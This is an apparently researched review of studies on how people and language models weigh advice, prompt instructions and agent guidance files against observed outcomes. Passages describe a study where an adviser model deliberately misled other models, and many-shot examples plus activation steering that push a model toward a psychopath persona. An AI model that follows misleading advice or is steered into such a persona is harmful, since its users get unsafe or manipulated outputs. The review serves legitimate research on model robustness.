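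The program also relies too heavily on its advisers' beliefs. The rules shape what an adviser experiences, the experience shapes what the adviser believes, and the belief shapes the message. In principle, a reader should reason back through all three steps. In conference slides on the work, Colas and colleagues explain that the program reverses only the last step and assumes that the adviser's beliefs are the true rules.

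Allowing for mistakes would make a large difference. Suppose advisers are wrong about green 10% of the time, whether or not it is deadly. A warning, however clear, could then multiply the odds that green is deadly by at most 9, because one adviser in ten would sincerely warn against it even if it were harmless. In the example, the learner would end up about 50% sure that green was deadly instead of 99%. The human players had at least read that the messages could contain errors, but the program had no equivalent information.

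### How much the advice helped

Without advice, the program solved all ten games within ten lives and the median person solved nine. Human-written advice cut the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the program.

Colas and colleagues also measured the area under each learning curve, scaled from 0 to 1. This is roughly the share of levels a player had completed, averaged over the available lives. The table shows how much advice raised this area compared with experience alone.

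| Learner | Human-written advice | Program-written advice |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Program | 0.04 | 0.088 |

Each game has four levels, so a gain of 0.12 means that people were about half a level further along at a typical point. The program gained only about a sixth of a level from human advice. It had less room to improve because it already learned quickly, but that can't fully explain the smaller gain, since it gained twice as much from messages that the program itself had written.

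Wording seems to explain much of the rest. Even when the program based its advice on what human players had experienced, other runs of the program learned more from that advice than from the players' own messages. The players used analogies ("orange is like terminator") and general tips ("take time to look for safe patterns"). Human readers can use these, but the program can represent only rules of the game, and such a sentence is about equally likely whichever rules are true. For human readers, the difference between program-written and human-written messages was small enough to be chance.

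The area measure combines a head start with learning speed. Some of the gain must be a head start, because a reader who knows how to win can finish a level on the first life. A version of the program that had the true rules from the beginning, the equivalent of perfect advice, solved most games within its first life. The figures don't show whether readers of ordinary advice also learned faster from each later life. Advice also couldn't improve final performance much in games that most players eventually solved anyway.

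Players' behavior during the games better shows how the messages worked. In four games, people and program runs that had read a warning about a danger died 37 to 67% less often. In *relational*, where players have to make new objects by pushing others together, those who had read about this found the key combinations 43 to 83% faster. Colas and colleagues assigned messages to readers at random but did not vary their content. An adviser who mentions a danger may also explain the rest of the game well, so the warning may not be the only reason these readers died less often.

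The researchers also found that messages that helped people tended to help the program, and they suggest that people and the program combine language and experience in similar ways. The correlation for the area measure was 0.17, so people's gains account for about 3% of the variation in the program's gains. Even a correlation this small could arise between quite different learners if some messages contain more useful facts than others.

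### A pointer to rules worth testing

To find out which part of the program made the advice useful, Colas and colleagues switched off the guided search, so the program used the message to judge candidate rules but not to choose which ones to try. Its score fell by 0.058 but remained 0.030 above the score from experience alone. The test probably used program-written messages, because these numbers add up to 0.088, the gain from program-written advice.

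On that reading, about two-thirds of the benefit came from the guided search. An ideal Bayesian learner would gain nothing from it, since it would already have considered every possible set of rules. But guidance on which rules to consider greatly helps a learner that can hold only 20 candidates. The *Civilization II* manual may have helped in a similar way. The split is approximate because the guided search also gives the message some extra weight, and switching it off removes that weight too.

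Colas and colleagues also gave advice to LLaMA-3.1-70B playing on its own, with a notebook in which it could record what it learned. The model did not do reliably better with advice, and it solved the first level in only three of the ten games. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because this one had trouble working out rules, making plans and carrying them out, so it could hardly have made much use of good information.

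Newer models play such games far better. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that reason in writing before they act on twelve games of the same type, and kept the full history of play in the prompt. The best model solved 65% of levels, while people solved 75%, and most of the models took about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. Botos and colleagues point out that earlier attempts had used LLaMA-3.1-70B and a separate prompt for each step. Their main experiment did not include advice from previous players, so it is still unknown how much a current model would gain from such advice in these games.

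### A false warning about green

About 11% of the messages contained errors. If that is 11% of the 200 messages that 40 people wrote, one for each of five games, about 22 readers received a message with errors. Colas and colleagues recorded errors when they coded the messages, but they report effects on learning only for other features. Longer messages helped readers more, as did messages that explained in detail how to win.

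Advice did harm in one reported case. In the game *avoidGeorge*, a message warned that green squares were dangerous, although they are harmless. The person who read it did not touch a green square in the first three lives, and neither did the program when it received the same message. Other players touched green squares about five times on average over the same period.

This observation comes from one person and one run of the program. It fits the earlier calculation about false warnings and is what one would expect from the program's planner, but it is too little to tell how often people react this way. Colas and colleagues do not report whether either player later discovered the mistake. The warning may also have done them little harm. A player wins *avoidGeorge* by surviving while keeping some green squares alive, and can create new ones by shooting at purple squares, so players may rarely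 need to touch green.

Another message contained the opposite kind of error. It told players of *relational* to push the blue squares into the orange ones, when blue has to touch yellow. Anyone who follows this advice soon sees that it doesn't work, though Colas and colleagues give no figures for how much the message hurt its reader's performance.

### Where advice made little difference

Advice did little to help people in games that depended on quick reactions, such as *aliens*, *missileCommand* and *plaqueAttack*. Players who have been told to shoot the pink squares and dodge the red ones still need practice to do it in time.

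The program gained little from human advice in *relational*, where people described complicated rules imprecisely, and in *plaqueAttack*, where they often left out things they had discovered. It did benefit in both games from program-written messages, which were more complete. Both people and the program gained from advice in *avoidGeorge*, where the winning strategy is hard to guess but easy to explain. Without advice, the median human player completed none of that game's four levels.

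### Bad advice on purpose, and longer play

The messages in this study contained few errors, all of them accidental. Colas and colleagues did not give some players a true message and others a false version of it, so they could not measure how the harm depends on the type of error or on trust in the adviser.

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) did vary the quality of advice on purpose, with six recent language models as the learners. The models had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, choose a good deal among listings that included a scam, or pick the one code change that fixed a security flaw. Another language model, which had the right answer, gave advice meant to help or mislead them, depending on the condition. On average, misleading advice lowered the success rate by about 41 percentage points and helpful advice raised it by about 20.

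When Robinson and colleagues asked the models to rate the advised action before taking it, the average rating was positive for helpful advice and negative for misleading advice. The models could often tell the two apart, yet misleading advice still greatly reduced their performance. This looks more like a bias toward choosing the advised action than a false belief about it, though being asked for a rating may itself have made the models more careful. They then added a procedure that uses such ratings to estimate how useful the adviser is, compares that estimate with the model's own ability, and decides whether to use the advice. The procedure brought performance under misleading advice back to about the level without advice and kept most of the benefit of good advice. The program in the video games does not estimate how useful its adviser is.

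Their tasks end with a single success or failure, however, so they can't show whether a model would stop trusting a bad claim over many attempts. The video games allow more learning, but 15 lives are still few, and in a further experiment Colas and colleagues passed advice along chains of ten learners with only two lives each. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people and language-model agents playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. People later corrected 11 of the 15 false conclusions they had accepted. The agents corrected 451 of 593, but that count covers only successful games, in which corrections were probably more common. These errors were the players' own, and a mistake they had read in someone else's advice may be harder to correct.

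## Tests of how language models weigh the prompt against observed outcomes

When a language model does a bandit task, the instructions and the record of past outcomes usually sit in the same prompt, and the weights stay fixed. The model can therefore learn only by processing that text. Researchers call this in-context learning.

In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference. On their account, training on text gives a model a large stock of hidden "concepts", each of which makes some continuations likelier than others. A prompt shifts probability towards the concepts that fit it:

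P(concept | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | concept) × P(concept)

The model then predicts the next words by averaging over the concepts, weighted by these probabilities. The prior, P(concept), comes from training. Instructions and observed outcomes both enter the formula as part of the prompt, so the theory alone doesn't determine how many outcomes it should take to outweigh a sentence of instructions, and this has to be measured.

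### A coin with a stated bias

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on coin flips because the correct estimate is easy to calculate. The researchers used small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2, and measured the probability each assigned to "heads" after a phrase such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model assigned heads a higher probability than tails when the prompt included no earlier flips.

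The researchers then stated the coin's bias in the prompt, in the form "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time." Models trained only to continue text mostly gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%, whatever rate was stated. Models further trained to follow instructions did somewhat better, mainly when the stated rate was 0% or 100%.

Listing actual flips worked better than stating the bias. Three flips noticeably improved the estimates, although even 100 did not bring them fully to the true rate. Gupta and colleagues conclude that evidence in the prompt outweighs explicit instructions, but their main experiments did not pair a stated bias with flips that contradicted it. They found that flips move these models more than a statement does. In the models that ignored the statement, n₀ was close to zero, so the flips had no competing influence to outweigh.

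They also measured how long old flips keep their influence. Their formula is the Beta rule from the worked example, except that it multiplies the old counts by a factor between 0 and 1 before adding each new flip. The best-fitting factor was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B, which limits the counts to a total of about 8 flips, and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version, which keeps the total below 2. Such a learner drops a bad prior almost at once, but it drops good evidence just as fast and never settles on an estimate. The fit may exaggerate this, because it came from sequences in which the coin switched from 75% heads to 25% halfway through, and discounting old flips is reasonable when a coin might change.

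### How many examples overturn a starting belief

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) describe more exactly how an initial bias trades off against the number of observations. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yes-or-no questions about whether it would say various statements. Before each question, the prompt contained up to 128 examples of an assistant answering as, for instance, a psychopath would. With few examples, the model rarely gave such answers. As the number of examples grew, its behaviour changed slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off.

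They also changed the starting point directly through "activation steering", which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity and so pushes it towards or away from the persona whatever the prompt contains. One formula describes both effects:

log odds of a persona-like answer = b + a × m + k × N^(1−α)

Here b is the model's initial leaning, m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and a and k set how strongly each of the last two acts. The exponent makes later examples count for less than earlier ones when α is above zero. The model becomes more likely than not to answer as the persona when the log odds pass zero, which happens at

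N = [−(b + a × m)/k]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose k is 1 and the model starts with a 1% chance of a persona-like answer, so its log odds are −4.6. If every example counted equally (α = 0), about 5 examples would bring it to the turning point. With α = 0.5, it takes 21. If the model starts at 0.01%, its log odds are −9.2, and it needs about 9 examples with α = 0 and 85 with α = 0.5. Diminishing returns therefore make a strong prior disproportionately hard to overturn. Enough examples will still overturn it, because the evidence term keeps growing as long as α is below 1.

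The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit, and 0.97 with the turning points. Bigelow and colleagues also tested Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Steering had no clear effect on some other models, such as Phi-4-mini.

This is good evidence that something in these models behaves like a prior. But the experimenters moved the prior by changing the model's internal activity, not by writing an instruction, and we don't yet know whether a sentence in a system prompt would shift b in the same way. The examples given to the model also all pointed in the same direction, and they demonstrated how to answer without showing what reward any answer had earned. A model can follow such examples without changing any belief about the world.

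In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed 100 coin flips, one per turn, to seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion weights. If 75 of the 100 flips are heads, a Bayesian with no initial opinion gives the next flip a 74.5% chance of heads. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' estimates frequently went too far towards 0 or 100%, so larger models didn't simply come closer to Bayes' rule.

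A model that answers 95% in that situation may still have estimated the coin's bias correctly, because the prompt asked it to predict the next flip and heads is the best single guess for any coin that favours heads. The measured probability can therefore reflect both what the model has inferred and how strongly it favours the likelier answer, and distinguishing a prior from a choice bias requires separating the two. In a second task, Samanta and colleagues found that larger models were better at working out which of four types of film viewer had produced a set of ratings, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of the viewer's next rating.

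### Learning from rewards

In a bandit task, unlike a series of coin flips, a model's answers affect which evidence it gets, so its starting belief does too. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) found that language models can learn under these conditions. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B became much more accurate when given a record of their own past answers and the rewards those answers had earned. When the researchers removed or inverted the rewards, the gains almost disappeared, so the models were using the rewards and not just repeating the format of the task.

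Language models may not use all rewards equally. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) fitted learning rates to a model's choices between slot machines and found that it updated more on outcomes that confirmed its earlier choices than on outcomes that contradicted them. If that is right, an instruction that determines the model's first choice could start a learning bias, even if it doesn't mention how to treat evidence. However, a habit of repeating choices can produce a similar pattern in this kind of fit.

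### Changing only the names

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested how far wording can override reward in a very easy task. The model chose one of three options on each of ten turns. In the main version, the options always gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and the prompt showed how often the model had chosen each option and the average reward it had received from it. Trying each option once was therefore enough to identify the best one.

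The experimenters changed only the names of the options. In one condition, the names were random strings such as "f4tjo5". In another, the names ranked the options as "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward". Other conditions used flattering and insulting adjectives, or names that suggest a value, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" for a farmer's fields. Each set of meaningful names had a truthful version and a misleading one, with the names of the best and worst options swapped. The experimenters framed the task as an explicit bandit problem, a choice of field to plant, or a choice of clothing to recommend.

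The tests used OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with ten repeats per condition. The table shows regret in the clothing task, scaled so that 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst. Trying every option once and then keeping the best gives a regret of 0.15. The last two columns show attempts to undo the effect of the swapped names by adding text to the prompt.

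| Model | Random names | Truthful ranks | Swapped ranks | Swapped, with a warning | Swapped, with a warning and an instruction to explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

OLMo chose the best option every time when the names gave truthful ranks, but swapping the ranks was enough to make it choose the worst option on every turn of all ten runs. It explored poorly even with random names, scoring about what a learner would get by staying with the first option it tried. Qwen's result is more telling because it explored properly when the names were random but stopped when they were informative.

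Austin and colleagues describe this as surface details overriding the reward signal, which isn't quite accurate for the swapped ranks. A model that chooses "Highest Reward" and receives 25 has no evidence against the name, because the other options might give less. The swap also gives a better option a name that falsely implies a low reward, which keeps the model from trying it and discovering that "Highest Reward" is misnamed. A Bayesian learner that trusted the names completely would do the same. The models' mistake was to trust the names too much and not use one turn to check them.

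In a further test that fits this reading, the experimenters lowered every payoff by 100, so the options paid −25, −50 and −75 and the differences between them stayed the same. With swapped ranks in the clothing task, Qwen's regret fell from 0.90 to 0.15 and OLMo's from 1.00 to 0.38. Unlike a payoff of 25, a payoff of −75 looks wrong for an option called "Highest Reward". The models apparently have a second prior, about what a good reward looks like, and explore when an outcome falls below it.

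Gemini was much less affected by the rank names, but it had trouble when the names appealed to general knowledge. With misleading clothing names, its regret was 0.56. In one run, it had to recommend shirts in a cold climate. A flannel shirt had given a reward of 25 and a midweight T-shirt 50, and a tank top would have given 75. In its written reasoning, the model dismissed the tank top as the worst choice for cold weather, and it had still not tried it by the eighth turn. It also went back to the flannel shirt after two rewards of 25, discounting that evidence because it reasoned that flannel suits the climate better. The prompt had described rewards as random draws, so two results were not conclusive, and a single run can't show how often this happens.

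### Telling the model not to trust the names

The action names were incidental labels, and nobody told the model that they carried information about payoffs. The text in the last two columns of the table, however, was an instruction. It was a warning that action names may be misleading, and the stronger version added "Make sure to explore".

A warning affects the model's beliefs, while a command to explore directly affects its choices. The command accounted for most of the effect on OLMo and Qwen, which tried nearly all the options when the prompt included both sentences. Gemini did better with the warning alone because it already explored, and the command made it use extra turns on poor options.

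Both additions usually raised regret when the names were truthful. For Qwen in the clothing task, the two together raised it from 0.01 to 0.17 with truthful ranks and lowered it from 0.90 to 0.19 with swapped ones. At those values, the additions lower average regret if names are misleading more than about 18% of the time. This threshold is for ten-turn runs, and in a longer task checking would be worthwhile even if misleading names were rarer.

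Austin and colleagues call the small number of repeats a major limitation and write that conclusive statistical claims need more experiments. Ten repeats are enough to take the extreme results seriously, but not to rank the models on the smaller differences. The models are also hard to compare because the experimenters limited OLMo and Qwen to 150 tokens of reasoning, roughly a hundred words, and gave Gemini no limit. Gemini's resistance to the names may come partly from being allowed to reason at greater length. That resistance was also less robust than the table suggests, since Gemini's regret with misleading ranks rose from 0.27 to 0.60 when the explicit bandit task had five options instead of three.

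### A first choice that hardens

Models can get stuck on one option even when neither the names nor the instructions favour it. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 look for gold on "Planet X" or "Planet Y". They ran 200 simulations of 100 trials for each condition and repeated each under four settings for how randomly the model picks its words.

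On the first trial the models almost always chose planet X, which the prompt mentions first. When both planets paid off 25% of the time, early wins led the models to keep choosing X. Under the least random setting, the models chose one planet at least 80 times out of 100 in between 90 and 97% of runs. DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of their losses. People in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs split their choices about evenly.

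This did not reduce the models' rewards, since the two planets were equally rewarding. In the other condition, X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%, and under the least random setting the models chose X on 95 to 98% of trials. This may partly reflect their initial preference rather than learning, because they also tended to start with X. Wang and colleagues did not report the reverse case, in which Y had the better payoff and sticking with X would reduce the models' rewards. A bad instruction would put a learner in the same position by making it start with the worse option.

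Wang and colleagues explain the habit of repeating a choice with the same kind of value-learning model that psychologists fit to people, and conclude that language models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically. This explanation seems incomplete. If an option pays a quarter of the time, its learned value settles near 0.25. Against an option still valued at zero, their model at its most deterministic would repeat the choice about 78% of the time, far less often than the language models did. A tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of what it earned would help explain the difference, and Wang and colleagues list it among the things to add to their model. It would act on choices directly, like the choice bias that best explained how people followed false advice.

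Making word choice more random did not produce useful exploration. At the most random setting, Gemini's reward in the unequal task fell from 74 to 50 per 100 trials. The models also had to answer with a single token, so they couldn't reason in writing before choosing.

Schmied and colleagues reported in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) that language models tend to choose greedily, taking whatever looks best so far and leaving other options untried. They also reported that reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning made them explore more. This training changes the models' weights, whereas the sentences added in *Semantic Bandits* changed only the prompt.

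### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to give a language model a false instruction about one option and then show it contrary rewards for long enough to find out whether the instruction loses its influence. *Integration of language and experience via the instructed bandit task*, cited in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), may come close, judging by its title. The nearest other results each lack part of this design. Gupta and colleagues stated a bias but did not contradict it, Austin and colleagues used names rather than an instruction, and Robinson and colleagues gave six models misleading advice, but on tasks that ended in a single success or failure.

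The experiment would be easier to run with language models than with people, because the researcher can write the record of outcomes. Suppose the prompt makes the false claim about option D from the worked example, and the record gives a well-established rate for the alternative. The researcher adds more of D's true results to the record until the model stops choosing D. With the example's payoff rates, the number of D outcomes at that point is roughly n₀. If the model never switches, the claim isn't acting as a prior. The model doesn't have to collect the evidence itself, so a failure to explore can't be mistaken for a failure to update. The researcher could then test for a choice bias by deleting the claim and keeping the record.

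The choice of models also limits the existing results. The coin-flip and persona studies used models with at most 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 generation or earlier, and the newest model in any of these experiments is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. None of the experiments tested the stronger reasoning models released since.

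## Studies of guidance files and written lessons in working agents

Working agents usually receive far more text than a single claim about one option. A coding agent is a language model inside a harness, the program that assembles the model's prompt, runs its commands and returns the results. When a session starts, the harness normally adds the project's guidance file, called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, to the prompt. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 open-source projects with such a file. Typical files describe how the code is organized, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. Many harnesses also have a command that makes the agent write the file.

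A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task. It contains a file called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts or worked examples. The agent first sees a one-line description of each skill and opens the full instructions if the skill looks relevant. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about 2 million published skills. The median length was under a thousand words in the sample they could copy. Developers can also train a model on tasks made from skills, which changes its weights, but in the studies here the weights stay fixed.

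Some agents write lessons for themselves. In Reflexion, a 2023 method described in *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025), an agent reflects in words on a failed attempt and uses the reflection to plan the next one. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) traces how later systems turned such reflections into skill files that agents keep revising. A lesson drawn from one attempt may be the result of luck, but written lessons let evidence build up across tasks, and agents need that evidence to overcome a false claim in a guidance file.

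### Skills from experts and skills from agents

Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Each combination attempted every task three times without skills and three times with curated skills, which people had written or selected for that kind of task. Every attempt started in a fresh copy of the computing environment and had to pass automatic tests. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

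A February 2026 survey had reported pass rates of 24.3% without skills and 40.6% with curated ones, almost the same gain from a lower starting point. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because the benchmark has changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that 79 of the current 87 tasks were also in an earlier set of 86, and that some of these shared tasks now have different instructions or skills.

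Skills helped most when they contained a procedure that the agent didn't know. In one task, agents had to identify places at risk of flooding from records of river flow. Without the skill, they tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. With the skill, which named the distribution that US government hydrologists use and gave the function calls for fitting it, they passed 68.5% of the time. The agents could hardly have found this method by trial and error, because they couldn't see the tests or get any feedback from them before submitting. The skill gave them useful knowledge at the start, but it didn't replace trials they would otherwise have made.

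The average gain is weak evidence of how much ordinary skills help on ordinary tasks, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter for quality. The study also had no control condition with irrelevant text of the same length, such as the shuffled manual used in the *Civilization II* experiment.

On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents passed less often with skills than without them. From the records of these attempts, Li and colleagues concluded that some skills prescribed a more elaborate procedure than the task needed, replaced an approach that the agent already handled well, or sent the agent to a tool that it couldn't debug. These explanations are plausible, but the largest drop, 7.4 points, is only 4 attempts out of 54, so chance could explain many of the losses.

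Three of the agents also wrote their own skills. One session read the task and wrote skills for it, with instructions not to solve it, and a fresh session then attempted the task using only those skills. All three agents did worse than they had with no skills at all:

| Agent | No skills | Skills it wrote itself | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
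| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The February survey had put the loss from self-written skills at only 1.3 points.

The agent wrote these skills before attempting the task, so they recorded no experience of success or failure and could contain only what the model already knew, guessed or found in the task's files. That explains why they didn't help, but not why they lowered scores. In Claude Code, the two sessions shared a single run, and in one case writing the skills used up the run before the second session had produced an answer. For Codex and Gemini CLI, Li and colleagues examined 12 attempts. In 10 of them, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills, so their content couldn't have misled it. Missing runs could account for 3 points at most, which leaves most of the 11-point losses unexplained unless the examined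 attempts were unusual.

One agent did follow a doubtful claim of its own when calculating an object's mass from a 3D scan. Its skill stated emphatically that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres. The second session ran the skill's script without checking, and its answer was out by a factor of 1,000. The curated skill included a warning against assuming millimetres. Even this example is less clear because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the tests to accept the millimetre reading as well.

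Belikova and colleagues got a more favourable result for model-written text. Their benchmark has 382 workplace tasks that draw on 22 skills, and each skill has a handcrafted and a model-written version. They put the text directly in the prompt, so no agent could overlook it, and called each model once per task, without tools.

They report that skills raised the share of fully solved tasks by 2.8 points on average. That figure uses either the handcrafted or the model-written version, whichever worked better for each model, which makes skills look more reliable than they were. Averaged over the 13 models, the handcrafted texts raised the share by about 0.1 points, from 34.1%, and the model-written texts by 2.7. The model-written version did better for 12 of the 13 models, but it raised the share of individual tests passed by only 0.8 points on average.

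The handcrafted and model-written texts differ in breadth as well as authorship, so comparing them doesn't show that models write better guidance than people. Each handcrafted text addresses one concrete scenario, while the model-written texts are broad references. The handcrafted skill for SQL, a language for querying databases, explains how to convert an unfamiliar database into structured data. The model-written one covers joining tables, ranking rows, diagnosing slow queries and more, so it is more likely to contain something relevant to any given task. A language model also drafted 288 of the 382 tasks, which may have favoured text written by another model.

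### Instructions that agents followed without success

Guidance files did much less for success rates than the curated skills did. Gloaguen and colleagues tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard collection of real software problems, and on 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written guidance files for their own use. Each agent attempted each task once under each condition, and automatic tests checked whether its code change worked. The table shows success rates on the 138 new tasks.

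| Model | No guidance file | File written by the agent | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 Mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither developer-written nor agent-written files made a statistically significant difference compared with no file. The developers' files beat the agents' own by about 4 points, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. On SWE-bench Lite, where only agent-written files were available, the average fell by half a point. Both kinds of file made the agents take more steps and raised the cost of running them by roughly a fifth.

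The files did change what the agents did. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. Some of that difference must come from the projects, since a file is more likely to mention uv if the project uses it. But agents with a guidance file also ran more tests, searched more and read more files than the same agents without one.

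The simplest explanation is that the guidance files mostly repeated what an agent could find out for itself. If a file saves an agent the two steps needed to discover how to run the tests, but its other instructions add five steps of checking, the task becomes three steps longer even though the file is accurate. Nearly all the files written by three of the four agents contained overviews of the code, but these didn't help agents reach the relevant files any sooner. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the other documentation from the projects, the agent-written files raised success by 2.7% on average. This fits the explanation, since an agent with good documentation has little uncertainty left for a file to reduce. It is weak evidence, however, because they left out Claude Code to save money.

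An instruction can also express a goal that the score doesn't measure. Removing the advice on testing from the agent-written files cut GPT-5.2's costs by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success. Developers may still want the extra testing. The same goes for style rules, which an agent can follow perfectly without passing any more tests. An unchanged success rate doesn't make such instructions failures, but it does count against a claim that the file helps the agent solve problems.

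In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects, with three attempts per task under each condition. The agents got no guidance, the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, or a set of reference pages to open when needed. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its attempts with no guidance and 55.6% with either form of guidance. Codex passed 58.8% with no guidance, 56.9% with the full file and 52.9% with the reference pages.

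Khatri then examined attempts that had failed only one to four tests. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired but wrote code that reacted after the login failed. In another, it identified the right rule to enforce but connected the check wrongly. Giving the agent more facts about the project would not obviously have fixed these mistakes. Two of the near-misses seemed closest to what a guidance file covers. Codex failed all 18 attempts at these two tasks, so the file never helped it. Claude Code failed one task every time and passed the other in two of three attempts without guidance, one of three with the file, and none with the reference pages.

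This study is too small to settle how much guidance files help. By Khatri's own simulation, a study with 17 tasks would detect a true 30-point difference only 57% of the time, and reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. Most tasks were also so easy or so hard for a given agent that it passed or failed every attempt, whatever it had read, which left little room for any text to change the results. The larger study by Gloaguen and colleagues is better evidence, though it too could miss a gain of a few points.

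The clearest sign that a true claim saved an agent work was in the time it took rather than its success rate. The guidance file for one project, opshin, warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with it, and 1.67 times with the reference page, which had the same content for this project. Its average time per attempt fell from about 45 minutes to 34. An agent without the warning has to discover the delay by waiting through it, so preventing some of that waiting is close to what a good prior should do. But Khatri noticed the pattern after the fact, and it is based on five tasks and did not appear with Codex.

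### Guidance that changes with experience

The guidance files in these tests stayed fixed throughout, so the agents' results could not correct them. Other methods rewrite the guidance itself. One of the best known is GEPA, which its developers introduced in *GEPA* (2025). It starts with a seed prompt and improves it with the help of a language model. Accounts in *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) and *KISS Sorcar* (2026) give the main steps:

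1. Run the agent with one of the current prompts on a small batch of examples.
2. Have a language model read what happened, describe the mistakes in words and propose a revised prompt.
3. Try the revision on the batch. If it does well enough, test it on a separate validation set and record which examples it gets right.
4. Keep a pool of prompts with different strengths, so that a prompt can survive by solving examples that the others miss. Sometimes merge two of them.
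5. Repeat until the budget runs out or the prompt stops changing.

*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes Agentic Context Engineering, a related method that generates attempts, reflects on them and then curates the resulting text.

GEPA accumulates evidence in the prompt, which the agent carries into later tasks. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes an example in which GEPA began with a one-line prompt for a set of mathematics problems. The first revision added a rule for presenting the answer and an instruction to prefer exact values to decimals. The second added a convention for multiple-choice answers and reminders about particular areas of mathematics. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 85.2% to 90.8%. The gain came from a single run, and at least some of the new text concerned how to present answers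 rather than how to find them.

*KISS Sorcar* summarizes a comparison in which GEPA scored up to 20 points higher than a method that trains the model's weights, while using up to 35 times fewer rollouts (complete attempts at a task during training). This suggests that rewriting text can use experience more efficiently than changing weights. The comparison is between two ways of learning, so it doesn't show whether a better starting text would have saved more rollouts.

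Revised guidance can also be correct but too specific to the tasks it came from to be useful on others. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) ran GEPA through two phases of learning on command-line tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195. The final prompt still contained all three lessons from the first phase, each tied to one named task, with exact file paths and error messages.

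Belikova and colleagues had five systems revise handcrafted skills after experience with either one task or five. Revisions based on one task lowered the share of tests passed on new tasks by 0.2 points on average. One system gained 14.9 points on the task it had learned from but lost 2.7 on new ones. Revisions based on five tasks raised the share passed on new tasks by 4.9 points on average, although results ranged from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 18. Even revisions based on broader experience didn't always help in other settings. A skill for handling PDF files improved results when the agent revised and used it for the same profession, but a version revised for project managers lowered results for data scientists, and vice versa.

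### How much the starting text matters

If experience can rewrite guidance, a bad starting text should eventually lose its influence. *ESPO* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It gave several prompt-improvement methods the same deliberately weak prompts on seven datasets. The prompt for sorting tweets by sentiment, for example, told the model to lean towards "negative". The starting prompts scored 31.1% on average. A method that only added worked examples scored 29.7%, apparently because it left the misleading instructions in place. GEPA reached 70.9%, and the paper's own method, also called ESPO, reached 74.7%.

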